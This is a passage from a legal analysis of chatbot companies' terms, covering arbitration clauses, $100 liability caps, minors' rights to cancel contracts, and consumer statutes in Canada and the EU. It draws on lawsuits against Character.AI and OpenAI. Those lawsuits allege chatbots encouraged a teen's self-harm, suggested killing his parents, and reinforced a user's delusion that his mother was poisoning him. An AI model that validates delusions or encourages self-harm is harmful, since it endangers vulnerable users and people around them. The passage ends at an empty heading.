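Section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, lets a seller exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable. It presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable if it covers personal injury from consumer goods, and California's version makes the seller prove otherwise. The presumption does not apply to commercial losses.

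Goods are movable objects, so the rule plainly covers a toy with a chatbot inside. A website subscription looks more like a service. If the same model gave the same dangerous answer through both, only the toy's buyer would have a clear right to the presumption.

The second rule comes from product liability law, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, states in section 18 that disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies do not bar or reduce valid claims for personal injury from new products. This applies even if the limit is fair and clearly written and the buyer ticked a box to accept it. For example, if a defective $20 toaster burns someone, the manufacturer can't use a $20 liability cap to reduce the damages it owes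 for the injury.

Each state's courts decide how far to follow the Restatement, because it isn't a statute. It defines a product as tangible property, but includes other items if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. If a chatbot counts as a product, the liability caps of all six companies would give them very little protection against claims by injured users.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

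A Florida federal court was the first to consider the issue for a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss her product liability claims, arguing that Character.AI was a service. Garcia included a copy of the resulting order in her Senate testimony (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

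Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025 that the app was a product for claims based on "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" within it. Courts had generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in cases over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida judge had allowed a product claim by someone hit by a Lyft driver who was allegedly distracted by Lyft's app. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

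Garcia complained about both content and design. She objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app didn't check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users block indecent material. Conway treated these last four as design choices and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of them. Separately, she allowed Garcia's negligence claim to proceed because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

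In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls her distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that no one can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is itself expression. He would limit product liability to physical objects.

His objection is too broad for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. It has more force against the woman with the hospital bill, because the defect she complains of is a false sentence. An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), is also against her. Two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the information in a book is not a product. But the judges contrasted books with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails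 to work as designed might also be a product.

She would do best to describe her claim in terms of design. She could allege that OpenAI let ChatGPT answer questions about drug interactions without checking a medical database, or without telling the user to confirm the answer with a pharmacist. A judge would have to decide whether that is a real design claim or a complaint about content reworded as one.

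Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending to AI the reasoning that courts had used for social media, where some judges focus on how a platform's features work. But it was an early ruling in which Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, so no appeals court will review the ruling. No later court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product.

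Conway's order also did not address Character.AI's liability cap. It supports the first step of an argument against caps, which is that a chatbot can be a product, but a user would still have to persuade the court to follow section 18.

### Canada's test

*Tercon Contractors v. British Columbia* (2010), a decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, provides the separate argument that a Canadian user would need against a liability cap. The province had excluded claims by companies that took part in bidding for a highway contract, and then awarded the work to a bidder that wasn't eligible. The judges split five to four on whether the exclusion covered this, but they agreed on a three-step test:

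1. Does the clause, properly interpreted, cover what happened?
2. If so, was it unconscionable when the parties made the contract?
3. If not, does some public policy outweigh the strong public interest in enforcing contracts?

The majority decided the case at the first step. It held that the exclusion covered losses from the bidding process the province had announced, but not losses from a process open to ineligible bidders. A ChatGPT user in Vancouver could make a similar argument about the words "under these Terms".

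At the second step she could use the test from *Heller*, and would have a better chance than with the arbitration clause. The fee payments and small claims exception that helped save Niantic's clause in *Petty* give a user a way to pursue her claim, but they don't make up for a $100 limit on what she can win. OpenAI could reply that caps are so common that this one was no surprise, but few users would expect a cap to apply to internal bleeding.

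The third step is for extreme cases, and the user has to prove that the policy applies. The dissenting judges gave the example of Dow Chemical, which sold resin for gas pipelines knowing that it was defective. An Alberta court refused to let Dow rely on its liability limits. A chatbot company that hid test results showing serious danger might lose its cap for the same reason. The third step overlaps with California's rule on fraud and willful injury, but a Canadian judge has to weigh the policy against freedom of contract before refusing to enforce a cap that would be void in California.

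### OpenAI's defense in the Raine case

Companies can also use their terms to argue that an injury was the user's own fault. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, blame ChatGPT for his death by suicide. OpenAI answered their lawsuit on 25 November 2025, mainly disputing causation. It said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

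OpenAI also relied on its terms. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company called Adam's use unauthorized because of his age and because its rules forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI added that users agree to use the product at their "sole risk" and not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. The article calls this a limited-liability clause, but in OpenAI's current terms those words are in the disclaimer. The company seems to have been disputing who was responsible rather than claiming that it owed the family at most $100.

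OpenAI's current terms weaken the age argument. They let people use ChatGPT from age 13 if a parent agrees, so being 16 isn't a violation in itself.

The larger problem with the misuse argument is that, in product liability cases, a company normally has to guard against misuse it can foresee. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, according to JURIST. A rule against such conversations doesn't make them unforeseeable, and the people most likely to break it are the ones who most need protection. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including by arguing that Adam had violated its terms (PC Gamer).

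The defense could work better against an adult who relied on medical advice. Even if a court refused to enforce the disclaimer as a waiver, OpenAI could present it as a warning that the woman ignored. California reduces an award by the injured person's share of the fault. If a jury found her 30 percent responsible for not asking a pharmacist, she would receive $56,000 of her $80,000. Her lawyer would answer that a sentence deep in the terms isn't much of a warning, especially if ChatGPT sounded certain.

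### Did Character.AI claim a $100 limit?

In *Testimony of A.F*, A.F. (2025), a mother from East Texas, told the Senate that Character.AI's contract capped its liability at $100. To support her account, she attached the company's March 2025 court filing requesting arbitration. In that filing, the company doesn't mention the cap and argues only that her son accepted the terms and that an arbitrator should decide every dispute about them. Character.AI has denied ever asserting a $100 limit in her case.

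The two accounts are compatible. A.F. testified about what Character.AI's terms provide, and they contain such a cap. A company can ask for arbitration first and raise the cap later, when the arbitrator considers damages. The filing therefore supports Character.AI's denial as of March 2025, but it does not rule out that the company would have used the cap afterward.

A cap can also deter claims without anyone invoking it in court. An injured user who reads that she can recover at most $100 may never call a lawyer. OpenAI's cap applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", but few users could work out that this phrase might exempt their own case from the cap. The qualification makes the cap easier to defend in court, but gives the company no reason to remove limits it couldn't enforce.

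### The case for caps

The best argument for caps is that a chatbot company charges little and can't predict what people will do with an answer. One subscriber asks for a recipe, and another relies on a spreadsheet formula in a $5 million deal. If the formula is wrong, OpenAI could lose more than 20,000 times what that customer paid in a year. Only the customer knew what was at stake, and they could have checked the formula. Without a cap, the company might have to charge everyone more or refuse to help with spreadsheets.

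The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, makes a related argument about liability without fault (strict liability). He thinks courts see the people an AI system harms but not the larger number it helps, so strict liability could keep beneficial systems off the market. This is an argument against treating chatbots as products, but it is less relevant to caps on negligence claims, because a user who gets a cap removed still has to prove the company was careless.

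Bodily injury is different from a lost deal. The woman can't judge how often ChatGPT makes dangerous mistakes, but OpenAI can measure it. OpenAI can also spread the cost of injuries across its subscribers, while she would have to bear an $80,000 bill alone. If one subscriber in 10,000 won $80,000 each year, the claims would cost $8 per subscriber, or about 3 percent of a $240 annual fee.

Free users would make the cost harder to cover. If the company had 19 free users for every subscriber, and all of them faced the same risk, the cost would be $160 per subscriber, or two-thirds of the fee. The company would then have to find other revenue, make the product safer or stop answering the riskiest questions for free. But a low price doesn't normally excuse a business from paying for injuries it carelessly causes. A shop that poisons a customer with a free sample can't limit her claim to the price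 of the sample. If unlimited liability would drive useful chatbots off the market, legislators could set a cap themselves, as the US Congress did for nuclear accidents, at a level now in the billions of dollars.

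## Harmed people the terms may not bind

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. The woman with the hospital bill accepted a chatbot company's terms, but her father, who followed the same advice, did not. He can sue the company in court for his own injury, join a class action and claim everything he lost. He would still have to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, which is harder for a stranger than for a customer.

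The father is a *non-signatory*, a person or company that did not itself accept the terms. State contract law can still bind some non-signatories. In California, an arbitration clause can bind them if their agent accepted it for them, if they claim the benefits of the contract, or if their close relationship with a user makes it fair to hold them to the user's agreement. None of these exceptions covers an adult who never used the chatbot and whose daughter had no authority to sign for him. Children, grieving families and business partners are harder cases.

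### Children who cancel the contract

California lets minors make most contracts, but section 6710 of its Family Code lets them *disaffirm*, or cancel, a contract before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. If a minor dies in that period, the heirs can cancel it. The company has no such right. By disaffirming, an injured teenager could cancel the arbitration clause, the class waiver and the $100 cap together, whereas an adult would need a separate argument against each.

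A minor can cancel a contract without using any particular words, and filing a lawsuit can be enough. But the wording may affect who decides whether the cancellation worked. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, a December 2025 case in northern California, a player of the mobile game *Coin Master* canceled "all contracts" with its maker. The judge treated this as a challenge to the contract as a whole, which an arbitrator had to resolve. A minor who wants a judge to decide must specifically cancel the delegation clause, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, and few children would know to do that. ChatGPT's terms avoid this problem by leaving the decision to a court.

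A minor can also lose the benefit of canceling by continuing to use the product. R.G., a girl who played on the gaming platform Roblox, and her parents sued the company in April 2025 over its data collection. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) accepted that the lawsuit showed she intended to cancel, but sent her to arbitration because she had played until at least 8 September 2025 and could not keep the benefits of the contract while rejecting its obligations. The judge allowed her to seek permission to add claims about any use after that date.

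This rule makes some sense for a game, but it fits chatbots badly. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots make young users emotionally dependent. If so, a child might be unable to stop using the product and so lose the right to cancel the contract because of the harm she is suing over. Her lawyer would want her to stop using it by the day she sues.

The judge had another reason for ruling against R.G. Her parents had downloaded the app, helped set up her account and supervised her use, and they had accepted the terms themselves. He thought her relationship with them made it fair to bind her too, even if she had canceled her own agreement. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with section 6710, which gives the right to cancel to the child. It also puts the children of attentive parents in a worse position than children who sign up in secret.

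In another case, Roblox argued the reverse, that a daughter's purchases bound her father. Damien Uhl had let his children play and had allowed his 12-year-old to open an account with his email address. The account was used for more than 160 purchases of Roblox's virtual currency, each on a screen that mentioned the terms. Uhl denied making some of them and was vague about roughly 130 others. Judge Todd Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California held in *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel* (2025) that Roblox had to prove Uhl made at least one purchase and had not done so. He also held that the daughter had not acted as Uhl's agent, because Uhl had told his children to ask before buying anything online.

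Robinson also held that Roblox had given up its right to arbitrate by first asking him to dismiss the case on the merits, even though the company wrote in a footnote that it "expressly reserves" the right. A divided Ninth Circuit upheld his decision in September 2026 because Roblox had litigated for nearly a year before invoking the clause (California Courts Newsroom's *9th Circuit says Roblox waived arbitration by litigating first* (2026)).

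The two Roblox cases depended largely on evidence of who had clicked to accept the terms. R.G.'s parents described their own involvement in their complaint, while Roblox could not show what Uhl had done. A parent who accepts the terms when paying for a child's chatbot subscription looks more like R.G.'s parents than like Uhl.

### The Texas case against Character.AI

A.F., the mother who told the Senate about the $100 cap, and another parent, A.R., sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Texas on 9 December 2024. A.F. sued on behalf of her son J.F., then 17, and A.R. on behalf of B.R., who was 11. The parents allege that Character.AI is a defective product that encouraged J.F. to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

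The dispute over arbitration went through several stages:

1. In March 2025, Character.AI asked for arbitration under terms it said J.F. had accepted. Google and the founders made the same request, relying on a clause about disputes "between you and Character.AI", as reported in MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025).
2. On 25 March, the parents responded that the company had "buried" the clause and could not enforce it against children. They nevertheless agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether it was enforceable, saying they had "no practical choice" (MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025)).
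3. The court paused the lawsuit. A.F. testified that once the family began an arbitration to have the contract declared void, Character.AI refused to take part.
4. An arbitrator found that one minor's claims fell outside the arbitration clause. In October 2025 a magistrate judge let that minor's strict liability and negligence claims resume in court, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

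A.F. said the parents gave in at the second stage because the company had made it clear that the family would otherwise be "stuck in appeals for years". That fear was realistic. A company that fails to get arbitration in federal court can appeal immediately, and since the U.S. Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Coinbase v. Bielski*, the trial judge has to pause the case until the appeal is over. Even a family with a strong argument can lose years while a child is in treatment.

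A.F.'s family is one of the two in this lawsuit, but it isn't clear that the October ruling helped her son, because Mealey's doesn't identify the minor, who could be either J.F. or B.R. The reported finding is also narrower than a ruling that children can cancel the contract, since an arbitrator can find that a clause doesn't cover a claim without considering whether the child could cancel. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so this lawsuit is unlikely to resolve the question.

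### Are ChatGPT's terms void for minors?

A mother identified as Jane Doe filed a class action against OpenAI in northern California on 13 October 2026, on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, over its collection of their data. She goes further than section 6710 by arguing that ChatGPT's terms, including the arbitration clause, were void for minors from the start, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026).

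Whether a contract is void or a minor must cancel it matters for a class action. If each child had to cancel, OpenAI could argue that those who kept using ChatGPT had not really canceled, as Roblox argued about R.G. A void contract doesn't need to be canceled, so Doe can propose a class of everyone in the United States who, since November 2022, clicked "Continue" while under 18 and then entered data.

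Doe relies on section 6701 of the Family Code, which lists a few contracts that minors can't make at all. They can't "give a delegation of power" or make contracts about personal property outside their immediate possession or control. Doe has to persuade the court that OpenAI's terms are such a contract. OpenAI could reply that what a child types is under her control until she sends it, and that the legislature meant section 6701 as a short list of exceptions. If the section covered every app that collects children's data, the ordinary rule on minors' contracts would have little left to cover.

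Her argument about parental consent is simpler. OpenAI lets people aged 13 to 17 use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, but the complaint says the company doesn't contact parents to check. Under California's Civil Code, a minor's claim to have a parent's consent "shall not be considered to be consent". If the parents had nothing to do with the account, this makes it harder for OpenAI to bind a child through them, as Roblox bound R.G. It doesn't by itself make the child's contract void.

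No court has ruled on the complaint, which also asks for a stake in OpenAI. Whether or not Doe wins, an injured teenager who has stopped using ChatGPT can already disaffirm the terms under section 6710.

### When a user dies

After a death, relatives often bring two claims in one lawsuit. A *survival claim* is the one the dead person could have brought. It passes to the estate with any conditions that person agreed to, including an arbitration clause. A *wrongful death claim* compensates relatives for their own losses, such as the dead person's income and companionship. States disagree about whether the dead person's arbitration clause also binds relatives who bring a wrongful death claim.

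| Claim | In California | In Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Survival claim for a dead user | Arbitration clause applies | Arbitration clause applies |
| Wrongful death claim by the user's family | Clause usually doesn't apply, except in medical malpractice | Clause applies |
| Either claim for a dead bystander | No clause to apply | No clause to apply |

California treats a wrongful death claim as the family's own. In *Daniels v. Sunrise Senior Living* (2013), a woman had signed a care home's arbitration agreement on her mother's behalf. A state appeals court held that she could still sue in court over her mother's death, because she had not signed for herself. California's Supreme Court had made an exception for malpractice in *Ruiz v. Podolsky* (2010), relying on a statute about medical arbitration. A chatbot company would have trouble using that exception, especially if its terms say that the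 chatbot is not a doctor.

The Texas Supreme Court held the opposite in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009). It reasoned that relatives can sue only if the dead person could have, so the arbitration clause that person agreed to binds them too. The ruling could matter for Grok, whose terms specify Texas law, although a judge might first have to decide whether that provision binds relatives who never agreed to it.

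Even in California, a family that avoids arbitration still has to deal with the other terms. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), after a scuba student drowned, a California appeals court held that a company can use a valid release signed by the dead person as a defense against the family. OpenAI could try to use its "sole risk" wording in the same way. The family would invoke the limits on releases in *Tunkl* and section 1668, as the user could have.

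If the user was a minor, the family has a better option, because section 6710 lets a deceased minor's heirs cancel the contract. Adam Raine died at 16, so his heirs can cancel his contract with OpenAI. That would also weaken the company's attempt to blame him for breaking its terms.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Many of the injury lawsuits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 cases from four California counties and recommended hearing them in San Francisco. One judge manages all the cases, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim.

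The arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms may not cover every claim brought by the plaintiffs who asked for coordination. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin used ChatGPT and are suing over their own injuries, so the clause would cover their claims if it is valid. Four families are suing both for themselves and as successors to a relative who died. If OpenAI invoked the clause, a judge might send the survival claims, which the families bring as successors, to arbitration and keep their own wrongful death claims in court.

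OpenAI does not appear to have asked for arbitration in any of the 12 cases, and Murphy's order mentions no such request. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, which the Raine family opposed. It had also asked for a stay, which Murphy found unnecessary once he had granted one himself.

OpenAI may have decided that arbitration isn't worthwhile. Because so many of the claims belong to families, it would have to answer the same allegations in both arbitration and court. Asking a bereaved parent to arbitrate would also attract bad publicity. And the cases are already in San Francisco, where its terms send any dispute that doesn't go to arbitration.

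A company that waits too long to seek arbitration can lose the right to it, as Roblox did. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but they have a similar rule. A plaintiff there has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company knew of its right to arbitrate and intentionally gave it up. OpenAI wrote the clause, so it would have trouble denying that it knew of the right, but it could argue that the pause during coordination explains the delay.

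Four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and Tech Justice Law, the organization behind the suits, expects them to join the same proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### The death of Suzanne Adams

One of the coordinated cases concerns someone who had no contract with OpenAI. Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. He killed her and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate says that she "never used ChatGPT" and that the chatbot confirmed Soelberg's belief that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. In *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) call the suit the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

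Soelberg's estate is also suing OpenAI, in a federal case that involves the same conversations. Soelberg used ChatGPT, so OpenAI could invoke the arbitration clause and liability cap in its terms against at least his estate's survival claim. It has no such argument against Adams's estate. Adams never agreed to the terms, her claim doesn't depend on them, and being a user's mother isn't enough to bind her, because an adult son can't accept a contract for his mother without her authority.

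The terms could still come up in Adams's case. OpenAI might point to its warnings as evidence that it took reasonable care, or blame Soelberg for how he used the product. But a jury would weigh those points as facts about what happened, and Adams never had a chance to read a warning.

Her estate must also show that OpenAI should have protected people outside the conversation and that ChatGPT, rather than Soelberg's illness alone, led to the killing, which will be harder. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal case in favor of the state one. He noted that a company might know about the risk that users would harm themselves without knowing about the risk to others, which could lead to different results (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). OpenAI seems to have asked the federal court to defer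 to the state court, not to an arbitrator.

As chatbots begin to act for their users, more of the people they harm may never have agreed to the terms. If an AI agent deletes a supplier's files or posts a false accusation about a neighbor, the victim can sue regardless of the user's contract. The indemnities in some companies' terms don't reduce what the victim can claim.

### Business partners that invoke the terms

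Google's request in the Texas case raises the opposite problem, because Google wants to use a contract it didn't make. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Arthur Andersen v. Carlisle* (2009) that the FAA allows this if state contract law does. In California, a company outside the contract generally has to show that the user's claims against it either depend on the contract's terms or allege that it worked with the contracting company to break them. Showing that the dispute would never have arisen without the contract is not enough.

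A partner company has a reasonable argument for using the arbitration clause, since a user who agreed to arbitrate with Character.AI shouldn't be able to avoid that promise by suing Google over the same conversations. But the parents in Texas accused Google of helping to build a dangerous product, a claim that doesn't depend on Character.AI's terms. Google was also asking the children to arbitrate even though it had not promised to arbitrate with them.

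Microsoft tried something similar when ChatGPT subscribers sued over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, a case listed in Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*. It asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration under the subscribers' contracts with OpenAI. In September 2026 he refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

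The result fits the California rule because the subscribers were complaining about a deal between two companies, not about anything OpenAI had promised them. An injury claim against Microsoft over ChatGPT's answers would be a closer case, since it would overlap more with a claim against OpenAI, but a claim for careless design still wouldn't rest on the terms. Companies can improve their partners' chances of enforcing the terms by naming those partners in the contract, as SpaceXSI already does for affiliates in Grok's class waiver.

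### Suits by public officials

An arbitration clause doesn't stop the government from suing. The leading case, *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), began when the restaurant chain fired Eric Baker, a grill operator, after he had a seizure at work. Baker had agreed to arbitrate any employment dispute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, sued the company in court and sought money for Baker himself.

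The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let the EEOC continue its lawsuit. "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty," Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, and the EEOC had not signed the arbitration agreement. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the agency was seeking in court what Baker had agreed to seek only in arbitration. The majority answered that Congress had put the agency in charge of its own cases. It added that Baker's conduct could still reduce what the agency recovered for him, for example if he had already accepted a settlement.

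*Waffle House* concerned a federal agency, but its reasoning extends to states. In 2023 a California appeals court held that Uber and Lyft drivers' arbitration agreements did not prevent state officials from seeking money for those drivers in court.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix explain that they coordinated their complaints but each sued in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy when it was harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and conversations that assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it.

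OpenAI's terms shouldn't block these suits. The states never agreed to the arbitration clause, a class waiver doesn't apply to a government suing under its own statutes, and the cap on what OpenAI owes its users doesn't cover penalties it may owe a state. State lawsuits also work well for the $20 overcharge that no subscriber would arbitrate, because an attorney general doesn't need each user to file a claim.

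But an injured user can't rely on a state to recover her losses, because attorneys general can settle for product changes or for penalties paid to the state. The woman with the hospital bill would probably still have to bring her own claim, under whichever terms bind her. A state's case might help her prove it, if evidence of what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's medical answers became public at trial.

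## Where legislatures have banned these clauses

A judge who finds a term unfair decides one case. OpenAI could lose to one user, keep the clause in its contract and rely on it against the next, who would have to hire a lawyer and make the argument again. When a legislature voids a term, everyone the statute covers is protected without having to prove that they lacked bargaining power or didn't understand the contract. The parties then argue about coverage, such as who counts as a consumer and which claims the statute protects.

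### Ontario and Quebec

Ontario's *Consumer Protection Act, 2002* applies if either the consumer or the company is in Ontario, and the rights it gives consumers apply "despite any agreement or waiver to the contrary". A ChatGPT user in Toronto therefore keeps those rights even though OpenAI's terms specify California law.

Section 7 invalidates an arbitration clause to the extent that it stops a consumer from using a right to sue in court "given under this Act". Section 8 lets a consumer start or join a class action over any dispute arising out of a consumer agreement, whatever the agreement provides. The parties can still agree to arbitrate after a dispute arises.

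The wording of section 7 could be a problem for an injured user who sues alone. The Act gives her a warranty that services are "of a reasonably acceptable quality", which no term can remove or vary, and she could argue that a chatbot that gets a dangerous drug interaction wrong breaches it. But her negligence claim comes from the general law, not from the Act, so OpenAI could ask the court to send that claim to arbitration. Section 8 is not limited to claims under the Act, so she might have a better chance of staying in court as the lead plaintiff in a class action than by herself.

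The province passed a replacement, Ontario's *Consumer Protection Act, 2023* (2023), but had not brought it into force as of April 2026. Section 14 would forbid companies to include several kinds of terms at all:

- arbitration clauses, and clauses choosing a court outside Ontario, if they block an action under the Act
- class waivers
- disclaimers of the warranty of quality
- caps on what a consumer can claim for breach of that warranty

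The second half of the first item would cover Grok's Texas forum clause, a type of clause the 2002 Act doesn't mention. The last item would settle whether a $100 cap illegally "varies" the warranty, since it is only arguable now that it does. Neither Act deals with caps on negligence claims, so a user would still have to rely on the general law on unfair terms to challenge one.

Quebec's Consumer Protection Act goes further. Section 11.1 prohibits any term that requires a consumer to arbitrate or keeps her out of a class action, and it isn't limited to claims under the Act. Quebec added the section in 2006, too late to apply to the older dispute in the Dell case. Section 10 prohibits terms that free a merchant from the consequences of its own conduct, and article 1474 of Quebec's Civil Code bars anyone from excluding or limiting liability for bodily injury. All three provisions are in force,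 so a user in Montreal who ended up with internal bleeding could sue in court, join a class action and claim her whole loss.

### TELUS v. Wellman

These bans protect only people who meet the statute's definition of a consumer. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *TELUS Communications Inc. v. Wellman* (2019), a customer proposed a class action for about two million Ontario residents with TELUS mobile phone contracts. He alleged that the company had rounded calls up to the next minute without telling customers. Most of the class were consumers, but roughly 30 percent were businesses, and all had accepted the same arbitration clause.

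TELUS accepted that the consumers could stay in court and asked the judges to send only the businesses to arbitration. Ontario courts had previously read a section of the province's Arbitration Act as letting them keep both groups in one class action, according to the law firm Siskinds. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by five votes to four. The legislature had protected only consumers, so each business had to arbitrate its own claim for a few cents a call.

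The dissenting judges thought it made little sense to split one dispute in two when hardly any business would arbitrate over so little money. But the majority's answer is hard to avoid if the statute covers only consumers. A lawyer named Waddell, quoted by Legal Matters Canada, said the ruling left it "up to the government to disallow arbitration" in class actions.

Chatbots make the line between consumers and businesses harder to draw than it was for phones. Ontario defines a consumer as an individual acting for "personal, family or household purposes". Someone who uses one ChatGPT subscription to plan meals, write invoices and ask about her medication is a consumer for some of those conversations and perhaps not for others. If she were injured, she would argue that a court should consider the question that led to the injury, while OpenAI would prefer that it consider why she opened the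 account. A freelance designer who lost a client because of ChatGPT's mistake would probably have to arbitrate under either approach.

### Whether free accounts count

The Ontario Act covers agreements to supply goods or services "for payment", which it defines as "consideration of any kind". Most people who use chatbots pay no money, but they may provide consideration by giving companies commercially valuable rights to their data. Under OpenAI's terms, free users let the company use their conversations to improve its services unless they opt out of training. People who use Grok without logging in give SpaceXSI, where the law permits, "full rights to use any data" for product development and training.

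A free user also has a simpler argument, that a promise is itself consideration. OpenAI can hold her to arbitration only by showing that she promised to arbitrate, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that she gave it nothing in return for the service. OpenAI could answer that if any promise counts as payment, the words "for payment" exclude almost nothing. Even if a court accepted this, it would probably still have to treat training data as consideration, so free users of ChatGPT and Grok most likely count as consumers. No Ontario court seems to have ruled on this for a chatbot.

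Quebec judges have disagreed about whether users of a free online service have a consumer contract. In 2011 one found that Facebook's users did not, because they paid nothing. In 2017 another took a view that fits chatbots better, treating Yahoo's terms as a consumer contract because the company made money from its free accounts.

### British Columbia changes its law

When British Columbia courts sent the *Pokémon Go* players and the Amazon customer to arbitration in 2023, they relied on the absence of any statute against it. Bill 4, which became law on 31 March 2025, amended the province's Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act, partly to address contract terms that force consumers into arbitration or keep them out of class actions.

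Some of its provisions took effect at once, while others had to wait for regulations (Ryan, *New Consumer Safeguards Under British Columbia's Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act*). The changes were in effect by 6 August 2026 (Jerome, 2026, *Amendments to B.C.’s Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act*).

A Vancouver user may therefore no longer need to challenge ChatGPT's arbitration clause with an argument modeled on *Heller*, which would probably fail. She would still need that argument to challenge the $100 cap on liability.

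### The European Union's list of suspect terms

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993) requires member states to pass national laws that put its rules into effect. It includes legislators' list of potentially unfair terms, but a judge decides whether a particular term is unfair. A term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if it goes against "good faith" and tilts the contract heavily in the company's favor. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term.

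An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on a company's liability for a consumer's death or injury and terms that let the company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. It also lists terms that hinder a consumer's right to sue, particularly by requiring certain kinds of arbitration. The list covers the $100 cap, the amendment clause that lost Blockbuster its case, and the arbitration clause. The directive doesn't mention class waivers, but they also hinder a consumer's right to sue.

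The list is only a guide, though. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice considered an arbitration clause in a Hungarian mortgage and left the national court to decide whether the clause was unfair, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Sebestyen v Raiffeisen Bank Zrt* (2014). Member states may be stricter, and some ban listed terms outright.

A European consumer still has a much easier case than David Heller did. She doesn't have to prove that she was vulnerable, and judges have to raise the issue if she doesn't. In a 2006 case about a Spanish mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that a consumer could have an arbitration award set aside because the clause was unfair, even though she hadn't objected during the arbitration. The directive doesn't require her to have paid, so free accounts are less of a problem than in Ontario. A company also can't avoid the directive by choosing the law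 of California or Texas if the contract is closely connected to the EU.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, applied the directive to the terms of six chatbots. They examined the terms as a European consumer would have seen them in November 2025 and concluded that several were potentially unfair. The clearest example is a DeepSeek term that applied Chinese law to users wherever they lived. More generally, they object that companies make users responsible for a chatbot's answers although users can't control how the model produces them. They also object to phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law", because a consumer would need a lawyer to find out what the law permits.

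Some of their findings need checking against the contracts. They report "as is" disclaimers in the terms of every service except Google's, but OpenAI's current European terms contain none. They also think EU law lets the French company Mistral require every EU consumer to sue in France. That is doubtful, because EU rules on jurisdiction generally let consumers sue in their home country, and one of the rulings they cite was about a contract between two businesses.

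### Group claims in the EU

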